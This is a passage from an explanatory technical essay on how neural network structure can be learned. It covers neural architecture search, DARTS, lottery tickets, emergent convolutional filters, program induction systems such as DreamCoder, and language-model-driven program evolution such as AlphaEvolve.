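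Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, describes a skull that the agents evolved. It changes smoothly when its network is disturbed and is less fractured than the skull from gradient descent, but its features are less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred one. Human users are probably not essential for getting a less fractured network, though they seem to help. The evidence is limited to one skull, and the agents had learned from pictures and text that people made, so human taste may still have influenced their choices. The experiment also kept NEAT, so it cannot show whether the improvement over gradient descent comes from the optimiser or from the lack of a fixed target. Testing that would require gradient descent without a fixed target, and Kumar and colleagues say that no such method is yet established.

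### From pictures to large models

Kumar and colleagues also see signs of FER in language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when the prompt was changed without altering its meaning.

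Such failures are weak evidence of FER, because newer models often fix them. GPT-4, for example, adds up chickens correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fix may hide the disorder, since the network trained to draw a skull also produces a perfect image despite its disordered internals. But if failures count in favour of FER and successes do not count against it, a model's answers cannot settle the question, and researchers have to examine its internal representations.

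The findings are mixed. Kumar and colleagues point to studies in which language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules, and to a network trained on the board game Othello that learned separate rules for particular squares. By contrast, *the world inside neural networks*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes models that represent days of the week and months in loops, and years along smooth curves. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces steps such as mapping a city to its state to small sets of units, and shows that altering those units can change the model's output. These examples show that large models keep some concepts orderly and separate, but not whether a model uses the same mechanism every time it uses a concept, as unity requires. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may do both, forming unified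 representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of rarer ones.

The skull experiment cannot test that idea, because a network that learns one picture never sees a second example of anything. A language model sees the same rule in many contexts, so a single mechanism can reduce its error across those contexts. Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and their pruning method produced no organised structure. But three unrelated objects give a network little to reuse. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on an increasing number of different skulls to see whether it eventually learns a single representation of their symmetry.

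## Learning the architecture itself

Do and colleagues had to use trial and error to find the depth at which their skull network became organised. Engineers make choices like this for every new network, and since 2016 many researchers have tried to automate them through neural architecture search. Some methods use a separate search process to try out whole architectures, while others turn structural choices into numbers that gradient descent can adjust. Related work gives a network every possible connection and examines which ones the trained network uses.

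### Searching from outside

NEAT had been evolving the wiring of small networks since 2002. Zoph and Le (2016) applied automated search to modern image classifiers in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They used a second network, the controller, to specify an architecture one choice at a time. For each convolutional layer, it picks the height and width of the filters (small sets of shared weights), then the number of filters. The search system then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through the data, and measures its accuracy on images held out from training.

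Ordinary gradient descent cannot improve the controller, because accuracy does not vary smoothly between a filter 3 pixels wide and one 5 pixels wide. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probabilities of the choices. The reward was the accuracy cubed, so 94% accuracy gave a reward of 0.83 and 92% gave 0.78. If recent rewards averaged 0.80, the update would make the 94% network's choices more likely and the 92% network's choices less likely.

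The search trained 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Its best design misclassified 3.65% of test images, 0.09 percentage points better than the best earlier design of a similar kind. In each layer, the controller could choose a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, which gives 64 combinations per layer and about 10²⁷ for a 15-layer network. But nearly all the available layers were convolutions, and Zoph and Le set the schedule for making the networks deeper.

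*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains that the number of possible architectures grows exponentially with depth and width, so most later methods search only for a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) evolved such cells in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. They kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step, their program drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one, and made one random change to the copy, such as swapping an operation or reconnecting an input. It then trained the copy and discarded the oldest network, however good it was, which stopped the search from settling too early on a few strong designs.

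Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about a week. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the two ended with similar accuracy, and both beat random choice. An enlarged version of the best evolved design reached a then-record 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories.

### Turning a choice into a number

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, cut the cost to a few GPU-days with a continuous relaxation, which replaces a yes-or-no choice with a number that gradient descent can adjust. Suppose a connection in the cell could hold a convolution, a pooling operation (which summarises a patch by its average or maximum), or a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged). DARTS uses all of them at once and adds up their outputs in proportions that depend on a score α for each:

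weight of an operation = e^α / (sum of e^α over all the operations)

With scores of 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials sum to 2.72 + 1 + 1 = 4.72, so the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the operations output 10, 4 and −2, the connection outputs their weighted sum, 6.2. A small change in a score changes this output slightly, so backpropagation can compute a gradient for the scores as it does for any other parameter.

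Gradient steps on the ordinary weights reduce the error on training images, while steps on the scores reduce the error on held-out images. When Liu and colleagues instead tuned both on the same data, in two different ways, the resulting designs had error rates of 4.16% and 3.56%, against 2.76% for this two-level method. They suggest that the scores had overfitted, or fit the training images too closely.

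The two levels also interact, because changing a score changes which weights are best. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one score a and one weight w. The training loss is (w − a)² and the held-out loss is aw − 2a + 1. Training brings w to a, so the held-out loss becomes (a − 1)² and the best score is 1. But if each step on a treats w as fixed, the gradient is w − 2, and a keeps rising until both a and w reach 2, where the held-out loss is 1 instead of 0. DARTS therefore takes a trial training step on the weights before it computes the gradient for the scores. In this example, a trial step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves w exactly to a, and the search ends at a = 1. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the trial step raised the error from 2.76% to 3.00%.

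### What happens when one operation wins

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operations with the highest scores and deletes the rest. In the example above, the connection's output would jump from 6.2 to 10, although the later layers had adapted to 6.2. These errors build up through the network. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) reports a mixed network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.87% to 10.34% after this step, about the accuracy of random guessing among ten categories.

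DARTS then trains the chosen design from random weights, so the collapse does not carry over to the final network. But the collapse does show that a good mixture is weak evidence that any single design inside it is good. The scores can also be almost tied. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) cites a connection whose three largest weights were 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170, so the top operation made up less than a fifth of the mixture. A high score also does not always mean that an operation is useful. According to *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021), skip connections tend to get high scores for reasons that make sense inside the mixture, and this becomes a problem when the highest score decides the design.

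One remedy is to add a penalty that pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 during the search, so that the network adapts to the choice before the final selection. Papazov and colleagues used a similar penalty to turn their arithmetic networks into discrete machines. The drop in performance can also be small without a penalty. *PEML* (2026), which uses the DARTS recipe to adapt language models to several tasks, measured a drop of just 0.7 points when it kept only the highest-weighted options.

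### Random choice as a rival

Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how little separated the expensive searches from the cheap ones, and from chance:

| How the design was found | Test error | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| By hand (DenseNet) | 3.46% | – |
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| DARTS | 2.76% | 4 |
| Best of 24 random designs | 3.29% | 4 |

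The random design had an eighth as many weights as the hand-made one and still made fewer errors. (Part of its advantage came from a training technique that the hand-made network did not use, which blanks out a patch of each image.)

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search more thoroughly than earlier comparisons, which had tried only one or eight random designs on Penn Treebank, a text benchmark. By stopping weaker designs early in training, they tried over 300 with the same amount of computation as DARTS. On CIFAR-10, this method reached an error of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. On Penn Treebank, where lower scores are better, a version that shared one set of weights among all the candidates scored 55.5, against 55.7 for DARTS. The same version scored 56.5 with different random seeds, so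 its results varied more between runs than they differed from those of DARTS. A hand-designed network scored 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 papers introducing search methods had released everything needed to repeat its results exactly.

If randomly chosen architectures perform nearly as well as those a sophisticated algorithm finds, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the search space. A DARTS cell has four internal nodes, each with two inputs and a choice of seven operations for each input, which allows about a billion cells. DARTS searches for two kinds of cell, so there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a random one is usually a respectable image classifier. Liu and colleagues also concluded that the search space is important. Search still helped, since DARTS made a sixth fewer errors than the best random design in their test, and Real and colleagues'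 methods beat random choice when each had 20,000 tries.

Later work has not made the advantage much clearer. *confopt* (Jha, Moradian and colleagues, 2025) reports that many claimed improvements over DARTS fall within the margin of noise. It compared seven gradient-based methods on nine variants of the DARTS space, and the ranking changed substantially between variants.

### Choosing among random weights

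A search space can also consist of connections instead of operations. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues freeze every weight at its random starting value and train only a score for each connection. The network uses the highest-scoring connections in each layer, say the top 30%, and ignores the rest. Whether a connection makes the cut is a yes-or-no matter with no useful gradient, so the method leaves that step out when it computes gradients. The update is

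new score = score − η × ∂L/∂I × Z × w

where I is the total input of the receiving unit, Z is the output of the sending unit and w is the frozen weight. The product Z × w is what the connection adds to the total, or would add if it were switched on. A connection's score rises whenever that contribution would reduce the loss, so a discarded connection can return.

On ImageNet, a network with 69 million random weights contained a subnetwork of 20.6 million that classified 73.3% of images correctly, as well as an ordinary network with 21.8 million trained weights. Training the large network's weights in the usual way gave 78.1%. In the best versions of the random network, all the frozen weights in a layer had the same size and random signs, so everything learned about images was in the choice of connections. Choosing 30% of 69 million connections can encode up to about 61 million bits of information.

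Extra width can stand in for training because a few random numbers can add up to almost any value. To approximate a weight of 0.63, a network could keep connections with weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.08 from ten random ones, for a total of 0.62. Ten numbers have 1,024 subsets and each further number doubles the count, so the number of random connections needed grows only slowly as the required precision rises. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites the resulting theorem that any ReLU network with l layers of n units can be closely approximated by part of a random network that is twice as deep and wider by a factor that grows as log(nl). *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends such proofs to transformers. Shen, Yao and colleagues had already found, in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted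 Transformer?* (2021), that a single layer of random weights, reused with a different selection of weights for each layer of the network, could reach 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers on two translation tasks, although the word vectors were pretrained.

*Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of such subnetworks as settled and addresses how to find them efficiently. The earlier distinction between what is expressible and what is reachable also applies to wiring.

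### Lottery tickets

Han and colleagues deleted most of a trained network's connections and kept the trained weights of the rest. The small networks left by this kind of pruning usually did worse if researchers trained them again from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed one step of the procedure:

1. Give a network random weights and train it.
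2. Delete a share of the connections, those with the smallest trained weights.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 2.

Frankle and Carbin trained a network on handwritten digits, removing 20% of its remaining connections in each round. After seven rounds, 21% of the connections were left, and the smaller network learned faster than the full one and was slightly more accurate. Even with 3.6% left, it matched the original. Frankle and Carbin call these subnetworks winning tickets, because their starting weights happened to suit the task. When they kept the wiring but drew new starting weights, accuracy fell below the original's with 21% of the connections left, whereas the winning ticket's accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9% were left. They concluded that the wiring alone does not explain a ticket's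 success.

Later experiments have complicated this. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that NEAT's innovation numbers solve. The order of a layer's hidden units is arbitrary, so the wiring found for one network may connect the wrong units of another. Adnan and colleagues trained both networks in full, matched units with similar activity, and rearranged the wiring accordingly. The rearranged wiring consistently worked better in the second network than the original did. But in these larger networks, neither the rearranged wiring nor an ordinary ticket worked well from purely random weights, and both needed weights from slightly later in training.

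A cruder feature of the wiring, the number of connections in each layer, may also matter. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) shuffled the surviving connections within each layer, and separately drew new starting weights. In two convolutional networks, both versions were about as accurate as the ticket. Both changes preserve the number of connections in each layer, so it seems to account for much of the benefit. In a small vision transformer, the ticket did clearly better than the altered versions.

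Pruning can therefore uncover useful wiring, but it requires training the full network several times. That training involves all the connections, and the sparse structure partly reflects its result.

### Networks that rewire as they train

Two methods that *Double-Scoring* uses for comparison, SET and RigL, avoid training the full network. They start with a small share of the possible connections, then regularly delete the weakest and add the same number elsewhere. SET adds connections at random, while RigL adds those with the largest gradients. RigL calculates the gradient for an absent connection by treating its weight as zero.

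RigL's rule resembles the way cascade-correlation picks a candidate unit. In the earlier exclusive-or example, both would choose the relu unit. The gradient on the missing output weight is ¼ for that unit and 0 for the copy of x₁. Because the gradient is positive, gradient descent would then move the new weight below zero, towards its final value of −2.

A network can also gain units without losing what it has learned. If an algorithm splits a unit into two copies and halves their outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same. The two copies would then receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the algorithm has to add a little noise to separate them. Architecture searches built on such transformations save computation by growing trained networks instead of training each candidate from scratch. Li and Talwalkar estimated that these searches still needed around 100 GPU-days.

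The gradient influences structure more in these methods than in ordinary training, but the designer still chooses the rule that turns gradients into new connections and, in SET and RigL, the layer sizes.

### Convolutions that nobody designed

Architecture search usually treats convolution as a predefined operation. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) asked whether a fully connected network could learn it. To separate the effects of local patches and shared weights, Neyshabur trained three versions of a shallow network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. The convolutional version reached 87.1% accuracy, the fully connected version 78.6%, and a version with local patches but no shared weights 85.9%, so most of the benefit came from locality.

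Neyshabur then trained the fully connected version with β-LASSO, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and sets to zero any that fall below a threshold. Accuracy rose to 85.2%, a record for fully connected networks, and the surviving connections of individual units clustered in small patches of the image. The method has no information about which pixels are neighbours, and would give the same accuracy if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, so it must have found the neighbourhoods from the statistics of the photographs.

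Li, Zhang and Arora's proof that convolutional networks need less training data is consistent with this result, because deleting small individual weights breaks the rotation symmetry that their strictest bound relies on. Neyshabur's network still depended on some human design, because its layers were sized to match those of the convolutional version. A fully connected network with the same depth and number of weights (about 256 million) but different layer sizes did worse.

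Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained local filters with plain SGD and no penalty. Their fully connected network had one hidden layer of 100 units. It had to separate two kinds of artificial image, one whose patterns varied over short distances and one whose patterns varied over distances twice as long. It got over 98% of them right, and about half of its units ended up with large weights only in a small region of the image. They measured this concentration with

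(sum of w⁴) / (sum of w²)²

which is 1/784 for a unit that weights all 784 pixels equally and ¼ for one that uses four pixels equally. In larger networks, the local units spread out to cover the image and resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

A control experiment showed that the data caused the local filters to form. Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images with ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The network learned this task almost as well, but its units developed wave patterns across the whole image instead of local filters. Local filters therefore depend on relationships among more than two pixels at a time. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how these relationships drive the learning of a single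 unit and found that their predictions also held for networks with many units. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) finds that repeatedly deleting small weights from fully connected networks also leaves local patches, without any added penalty.

The emergent structure is an inefficient imitation of a convolution. Each local unit has its own weights, so the network stores many near-copies of a filter that a convolutional layer stores once. One of Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments used 40 million training images of only 400 pixels each. Neyshabur also cites a 2019 study in which d'Ascoli and colleagues placed convolutional solutions inside fully connected networks and found that SGD has difficulty reaching the regions where these solutions lie.

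### Language models as designers

Since 2025, language models have been able to propose a design, write the code for it, run the test and use the result in the next proposal. One such system, ASI-Arch, appeared in July 2025. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, which takes less compute than the standard attention mechanism in transformers, and its developers counted 106 of the resulting designs as state of the art. The experiments took 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 each, which is far too little to train a large language model. Gains at that scale may not hold at larger ones. The five-parameter transformer for addition in *Infinity Machine* also came from an agent, but the agent set the weights itself, so the design is not evidence of a better architecture for learning. A closely related approach uses language models to evolve ordinary programs.

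People designed the transformer, including its attention mechanism and residual stream, but automated search has contributed some details to large language models. In 2017, Google researchers searched combinations of simple mathematical functions and selected Swish, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. Other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand. A gated form of it is now standard in many open-weight language models, including Meta's Llama series. In 2021, another Google search started from the transformer and produced a variant called Primer. Most of its gain came from squaring the output of ReLU and adding a small convolution to the attention mechanism. Google reported that a Primer model with 1.9 billion parameters needed a third as much training computation as a standard transformer to reach the same performance on one test. The developers of the strongest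 current models do not publish their full designs, so outsiders cannot tell how much automated search has added recently.

Few architectural changes last, whatever their origin. *Learned Structures*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, argues that the only changes that help at every scale are those that keep training numerically stable and those that give the network new ways to route information. The main example of the second kind is the mixture of experts, in which a network has several alternative sets of weights and learns which to use for each input. The essay suggests that such mechanisms are useless early in training and become valuable once the network has learned simpler patterns, but offers no experiments to support this. If the essay is right, the most productive architectures leave more of the structure for gradient descent to determine, so the best use of an outer search may be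 to find designs that need less searching.

### Where the fixed part went

Each of these methods makes something learnable that an engineer would otherwise have fixed, and each depends on a new fixed part.

| Method | What people still fix | What learning determines |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, evolution, DARTS | The list of operations, the size of a cell and how cells stack | The operations and wiring inside a cell |
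| Masks and lottery tickets | The full network and the share of connections to keep | Which connections remain |
| Growing and rewiring | The rule for adding connections or units | When and where they appear |
| Fully connected layers | The number and size of the layers | Which pixels each unit uses |
| Language models as designers | The starting design, the test and the budget | The code of the network |

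Perfors's argument about latent hypothesis spaces predicts this pattern. DARTS is the clearest case, because it represents an architecture as a set of parameters that gradient descent adjusts like any other weights. It cannot choose an operation outside its list of candidate operations. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) notes that the successful methods of this type also need people to supply a different overall network for each kind of problem.

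Moving the fixed part up a level is still worthwhile, though some moves open up more new designs than others. A cell search with a billion options contains mostly variations on what its designers already knew, which is why random choice does so well there. Fully connected layers can represent far more structures, including wiring that their designers never listed, but training needs much more data to find it. A language model that writes code has the largest space, since a general programming language can express any network that a computer can run. Its search is limited by the compute needed to test each design and by the model's inductive bias, which comes largely from text about architectures that people have already tried.

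## Learning by searching for programs

A language model searches among programs when it writes the code for a new network, tests it and revises it. Researchers call this kind of learning program induction, which means finding a program that explains a set of examples. The result is source code that a person can read. Some researchers believe ordinary training also finds programs, but these would be hidden in the network's weights.

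The learner starts with a language made up of basic operations, called primitives, and rules for combining them. Suppose a toy language has five primitives that act on a list of numbers: sort it, reverse it, drop the first number, drop the last number, and double every number. The learner sees one example, in which [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 4]. Dropping the first number and doubling the rest would explain it, but so would sorting the list, dropping the last number and doubling the rest. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) follows the usual rule that a shorter program is more probable before the learner sees any examples, which favours the first explanation. A second example, in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 4], would rule out the shorter program, which predicts [4, 6].

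The search is difficult because this language has 5ⁿ programs with n steps. A computer that tests a million programs per second would take about ten seconds to test all the 10-step programs, but three years for the 20-step ones and 30 million years for the 30-step ones. For a long time, people made the search manageable by designing a special language for each kind of task, so that the useful programs were short. Microsoft Excel includes a tool of this kind for editing text. Such a tool can learn from an example that turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T." that "Grace Hopper" should become "G.H."

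### Handwritten characters as programs

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) treats a handwritten character as a program for moving a pen. The program specifies the number of strokes, the simple movements in each stroke, and where each stroke begins, for instance at the end of an earlier one. Running it draws the character, with some random variation each time. The method, Bayesian program learning, used stroke recordings and images of characters from 30 alphabets to learn a set of pen movements and what variation to expect.

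From one image of an unfamiliar character, the system proposes several programs that could have drawn it and improves the best ones. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it calculates how probable that image is under those programs. In the main test, people and machines were given one example and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, so random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

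| Learner | Errors after learning from 30 alphabets | Errors after learning from 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | 4.3%, 4.0% |
| The same, limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% | – |
| Convolutional network designed for one-example tasks | 8.0% | – |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0%, 22.3% |

The system could also draw. When judges compared nine new drawings by people with nine by the system, they identified the system's 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

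The program system needed much less background experience than the network because people had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, while the network was given only pixels. Gradient descent can supply some of this knowledge from other tasks, as it did when Bencomo and colleagues trained the starting weights of their networks.

### A language that grows

Ellis and colleagues wanted a system that would develop its own special language. DreamCoder starts with general primitives and a set of tasks, usually 100 to 200, and repeats three phases:

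1. Waking: search for programs that solve the tasks, trying first the ones that a neural network considers likely.
2. Abstraction: find fragments that the solutions share, and add the most useful ones to the library of primitives.
3. Dreaming: train the neural network on the solved tasks and on new problems made by running random programs from the library.

The second phase aims to minimize the combined length of the library and the solutions. Suppose ten programs share a six-part fragment. Writing it out in every program takes 60 parts. Defining it once in the library takes six parts, and each of the ten programs needs one part to call it, for a total of 16. A fragment that appears only once is not worth adding, because the total would rise from six parts to seven.

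Shorter programs are also much easier to find. In the toy language, a nine-step program that contains a six-step fragment is one of 5⁹, or about two million. Once the fragment becomes a sixth primitive, the same program has four steps and is one of 6⁴ = 1,296. But a nine-step program without the fragment is now one of about ten million. The neural network counters this by narrowing the options at each step. If it correctly reduces six options to two, a four-step search has only 16 programs to try.

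Programs may share a fragment that appears only after the system rewrites them. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number both apply an operation to each item. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite these two programs, which DreamCoder stores in a data structure with a million nodes that it can compute in minutes.

Trained on list-processing tasks, DreamCoder built an operation that filters a list, used it to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. The resulting sorting program makes five calls to library functions. Written in the original primitives, it would make 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with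 ten minutes for each problem. It also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, given as tables of numbers, after inventing parts of vector algebra. According to Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a later system called Stitch finds the code fragments that programs share several orders of magnitude faster.

Every function added to the library abbreviates something the starting language could already express, so the library changes only which programs the system can find, and Fodor's conclusion still holds.

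DreamCoder uses gradient descent to train the network that guides its search and, in curve-fitting tasks, to set the constants. For data from 1.7x² − 2.1x + 1.8, the search finds a formula with three adjustable constants, and for data from 2.3/(x − 2.8), it finds a formula with two. A penalty on each constant discourages unnecessary ones. In these tasks, as critics of gradient descent would expect, a discrete search chooses the form of the formula and gradients tune the numbers.

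### Gradient descent as the search method

Gradient descent might also be able to choose a program's form. DARTS used a continuous relaxation to choose the operations in a network, and the same method works for programs. The system replaces each choice of instruction with a set of probabilities, runs all the options, and weights each result by its probability. Gradient descent then adjusts the probabilities until they settle on one program.

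*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compared gradient descent with three constraint solvers on 12 tasks. Each task consisted of a simple machine with blanks where its program should go, plus 5 to 16 examples. Each solver got one attempt of up to four hours, while gradient descent usually got 2,400 attempts, with 20 random starts at each of 120 settings. The table shows some of the results, with the success rate of gradient descent at its best setting and the time taken by Sketch, the strongest solver.

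| Task | Machine | Successful runs, gradient descent | Time, Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip every bit | Turing machine | 100% | 3.1 seconds |
| Subtract one from a binary number | Turing machine | 25% | 3.3 seconds |
| Add two bits and a carry | Logic circuit | 0% | 3.5 seconds |
| Add two 2-bit numbers | Logic circuit | 0% | 355 seconds |
| Look up an item in an array | Assembly language | 90% | 3.8 seconds |
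| Find the kth item in a linked list | Assembly language | 0% | 17 seconds |

Sketch solved all 12 tasks, the other two solvers solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. With five times as many steps, gradient descent found the circuit for adding two bits and a carry in 3 runs out of 2,400.

To see why it got stuck, Gaunt and colleagues designed a puzzle with an obvious answer. Some bits form a ring, the first bit is 0, and every bit must equal its neighbours, so all of them must be 0. A solver can work its way around the ring. Gradient descent starts with a random probability for each bit, and a stretch of the ring may settle on 1 instead. The bit at the edge of that stretch then has one neighbour at 0 and one at 1. If p is the probability that this bit is 1, its part of the loss is

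−log(1 − p) − log p

which is lowest at p = ½. A bit at ½ agrees with its neighbour half the time whatever the neighbour's value, so it sends the neighbour no signal to change. The stretch of 1s therefore stays where it is, although a perfect solution exists.

A ring of K bits has at least 2^((K−1)/2) traps like this, or more than 10¹⁹ for 128 bits. Plain gradient descent solved the puzzle in 53% of runs with 8 bits, 14% with 16 and none with 32. With added noise and other standard remedies, it could solve 64 bits, but no setting worked for 128. Each bit in the ring gets a clear signal, but together the signals lead to a compromise that is not a program. The obstacle is different in learning a hidden parity, where the gradient carries almost no information about the target.

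Gaunt and colleagues also found that spare gates and wires make the traps less common. Gradient descent found one small two-gate circuit from 36% of random starts, and from 60% when given a spare gate and a spare wire. Spares also helped with the circuit for adding two bits and a carry, whereas larger problems generally slowed the solvers down. Gradient descent is therefore poorly suited to searching for the smallest possible program, and better suited to ordinary neural networks, which have far more units than they need. Someone then has to remove the parts that do nothing, as with pruning.

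### Rules with adjustable weights

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) applies continuous relaxation to logical rules. In one task, the system gets the even and odd numbers up to 10 and the fact that each number follows the one before. In one solution it found, a number is even if it is zero or two more than an even number. The system had to invent the relation "two more than", which it defined as taking the next number twice.

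People supply a template that limits the number of rules and variables. The system generates every rule that fits the template, scores each possible pair of rules, and turns the scores into weights with the same formula as DARTS. It then applies all the pairs at once for a fixed number of steps, using degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the scores.

Small choices in this design affect whether training gets stuck. At first, the system combined the value of an earlier conclusion, x, with that of a new one, y, by taking the larger. The smaller value didn't affect the result, so it received no gradient, and the system learned one definition of even numbers in only 34% of runs. When the system used x + y − xy instead, both values received a gradient whenever both were below 1, and every run succeeded.

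Success on harder tasks still depended on the random starting point. The rule for multiples of three needs two invented relations, and only 10% of 200 random starts found it. Evans and Grefenstette explain that the loss in such problems is "spiky", with many poor local minima. They therefore train from about 100 starting points and keep the run with the lowest training error. At a 10% success rate, the probability that all 100 fail is about 0.003%. Selecting by training error is safe because the system can express only general rules. It learned multiples of three from the numbers 0 to 6, and its rules work for numbers of any size.

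This time gradient descent was competitive with discrete search. With 24 hours per task, the relaxed system solved all 20 test problems, while Metagol, a leading logic-based program, went into infinite loops on three. With 10% of the examples mislabelled, the relaxed system's mean squared error stayed at or below 0.005 on five of six tasks. Its main limit is memory. It stores a weight for every pair of rules, so it could not attempt some larger problems that Metagol solves. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) does without the rule templates and reports more stable learning from noisy data than earlier systems of this kind.

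Gradients can also help a discrete search without replacing it. NEAR, a method Chaudhuri describes, fills the unfinished parts of a program with small neural networks and trains them. If the result still performs badly, no way of finishing the program is likely to perform well, so the search tries other programs. NEAR produced a short program that recognises when one laboratory mouse sniffs another. Its accuracy was 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent network, and a person can read the program as a rule about distance and acceleration.

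### Language models that propose programs

DreamCoder's neural network learns from a few hundred tasks and its own inventions which programs are likely. Large language models have already learned from a vast amount of human code, and the leading systems now use them to propose programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch did this in 2023 for short functions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can change whole codebases, as *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) explains.

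*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the procedure. People write instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The system then repeats a loop:

1. Pick some programs from a database and put them in a prompt.
2. Ask a language model to modify them.
3. Run the new programs and score them.
4. Add the best correct ones to the database, keeping some variety in features such as program length.

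No step requires a gradient of the score, so the score is free to jump when the program changes. NEAT used random mutations where this method uses a language model.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Larger matrices can be multiplied by applying the method repeatedly. Two 1,024×1,024 matrices require five levels, for a total of 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications. This is about 10% fewer than the 49⁵ needed with Strassen's method.

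AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The program it started from used gradient descent. A multiplication method consists of a list of coefficients, which gradient descent can adjust until the results are nearly right. The coefficients must then be brought to values that make the method exact. The language model changed the search procedure by rewriting parts of the program, such as its loss function and how it chose starting values.

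Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), its announcement of the system, reports that the system matched the best known result on about 75% of the problems and beat it on about 20%.

Others have since obtained similar results more cheaply. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, at a total cost of $28. That system is a single Python script that calls a language model once per round and keeps only the current best program. The resulting program uses a gradient-based method to move the circles from many starting arrangements, then calculates the largest radii that fit.

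The searches have also moved to harder problems. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, used teams of AI agents to improve algorithms for simulating chemistry and fusion on quantum computers. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents ran on Gemini 4 and proved their algorithms correct in the proof checker Lean. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) applies program search to neural networks. It keeps a transformer's weights frozen and searches for code that controls how the transformer repeats its computation, so everything the search learns is in the code.

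### What the searches change

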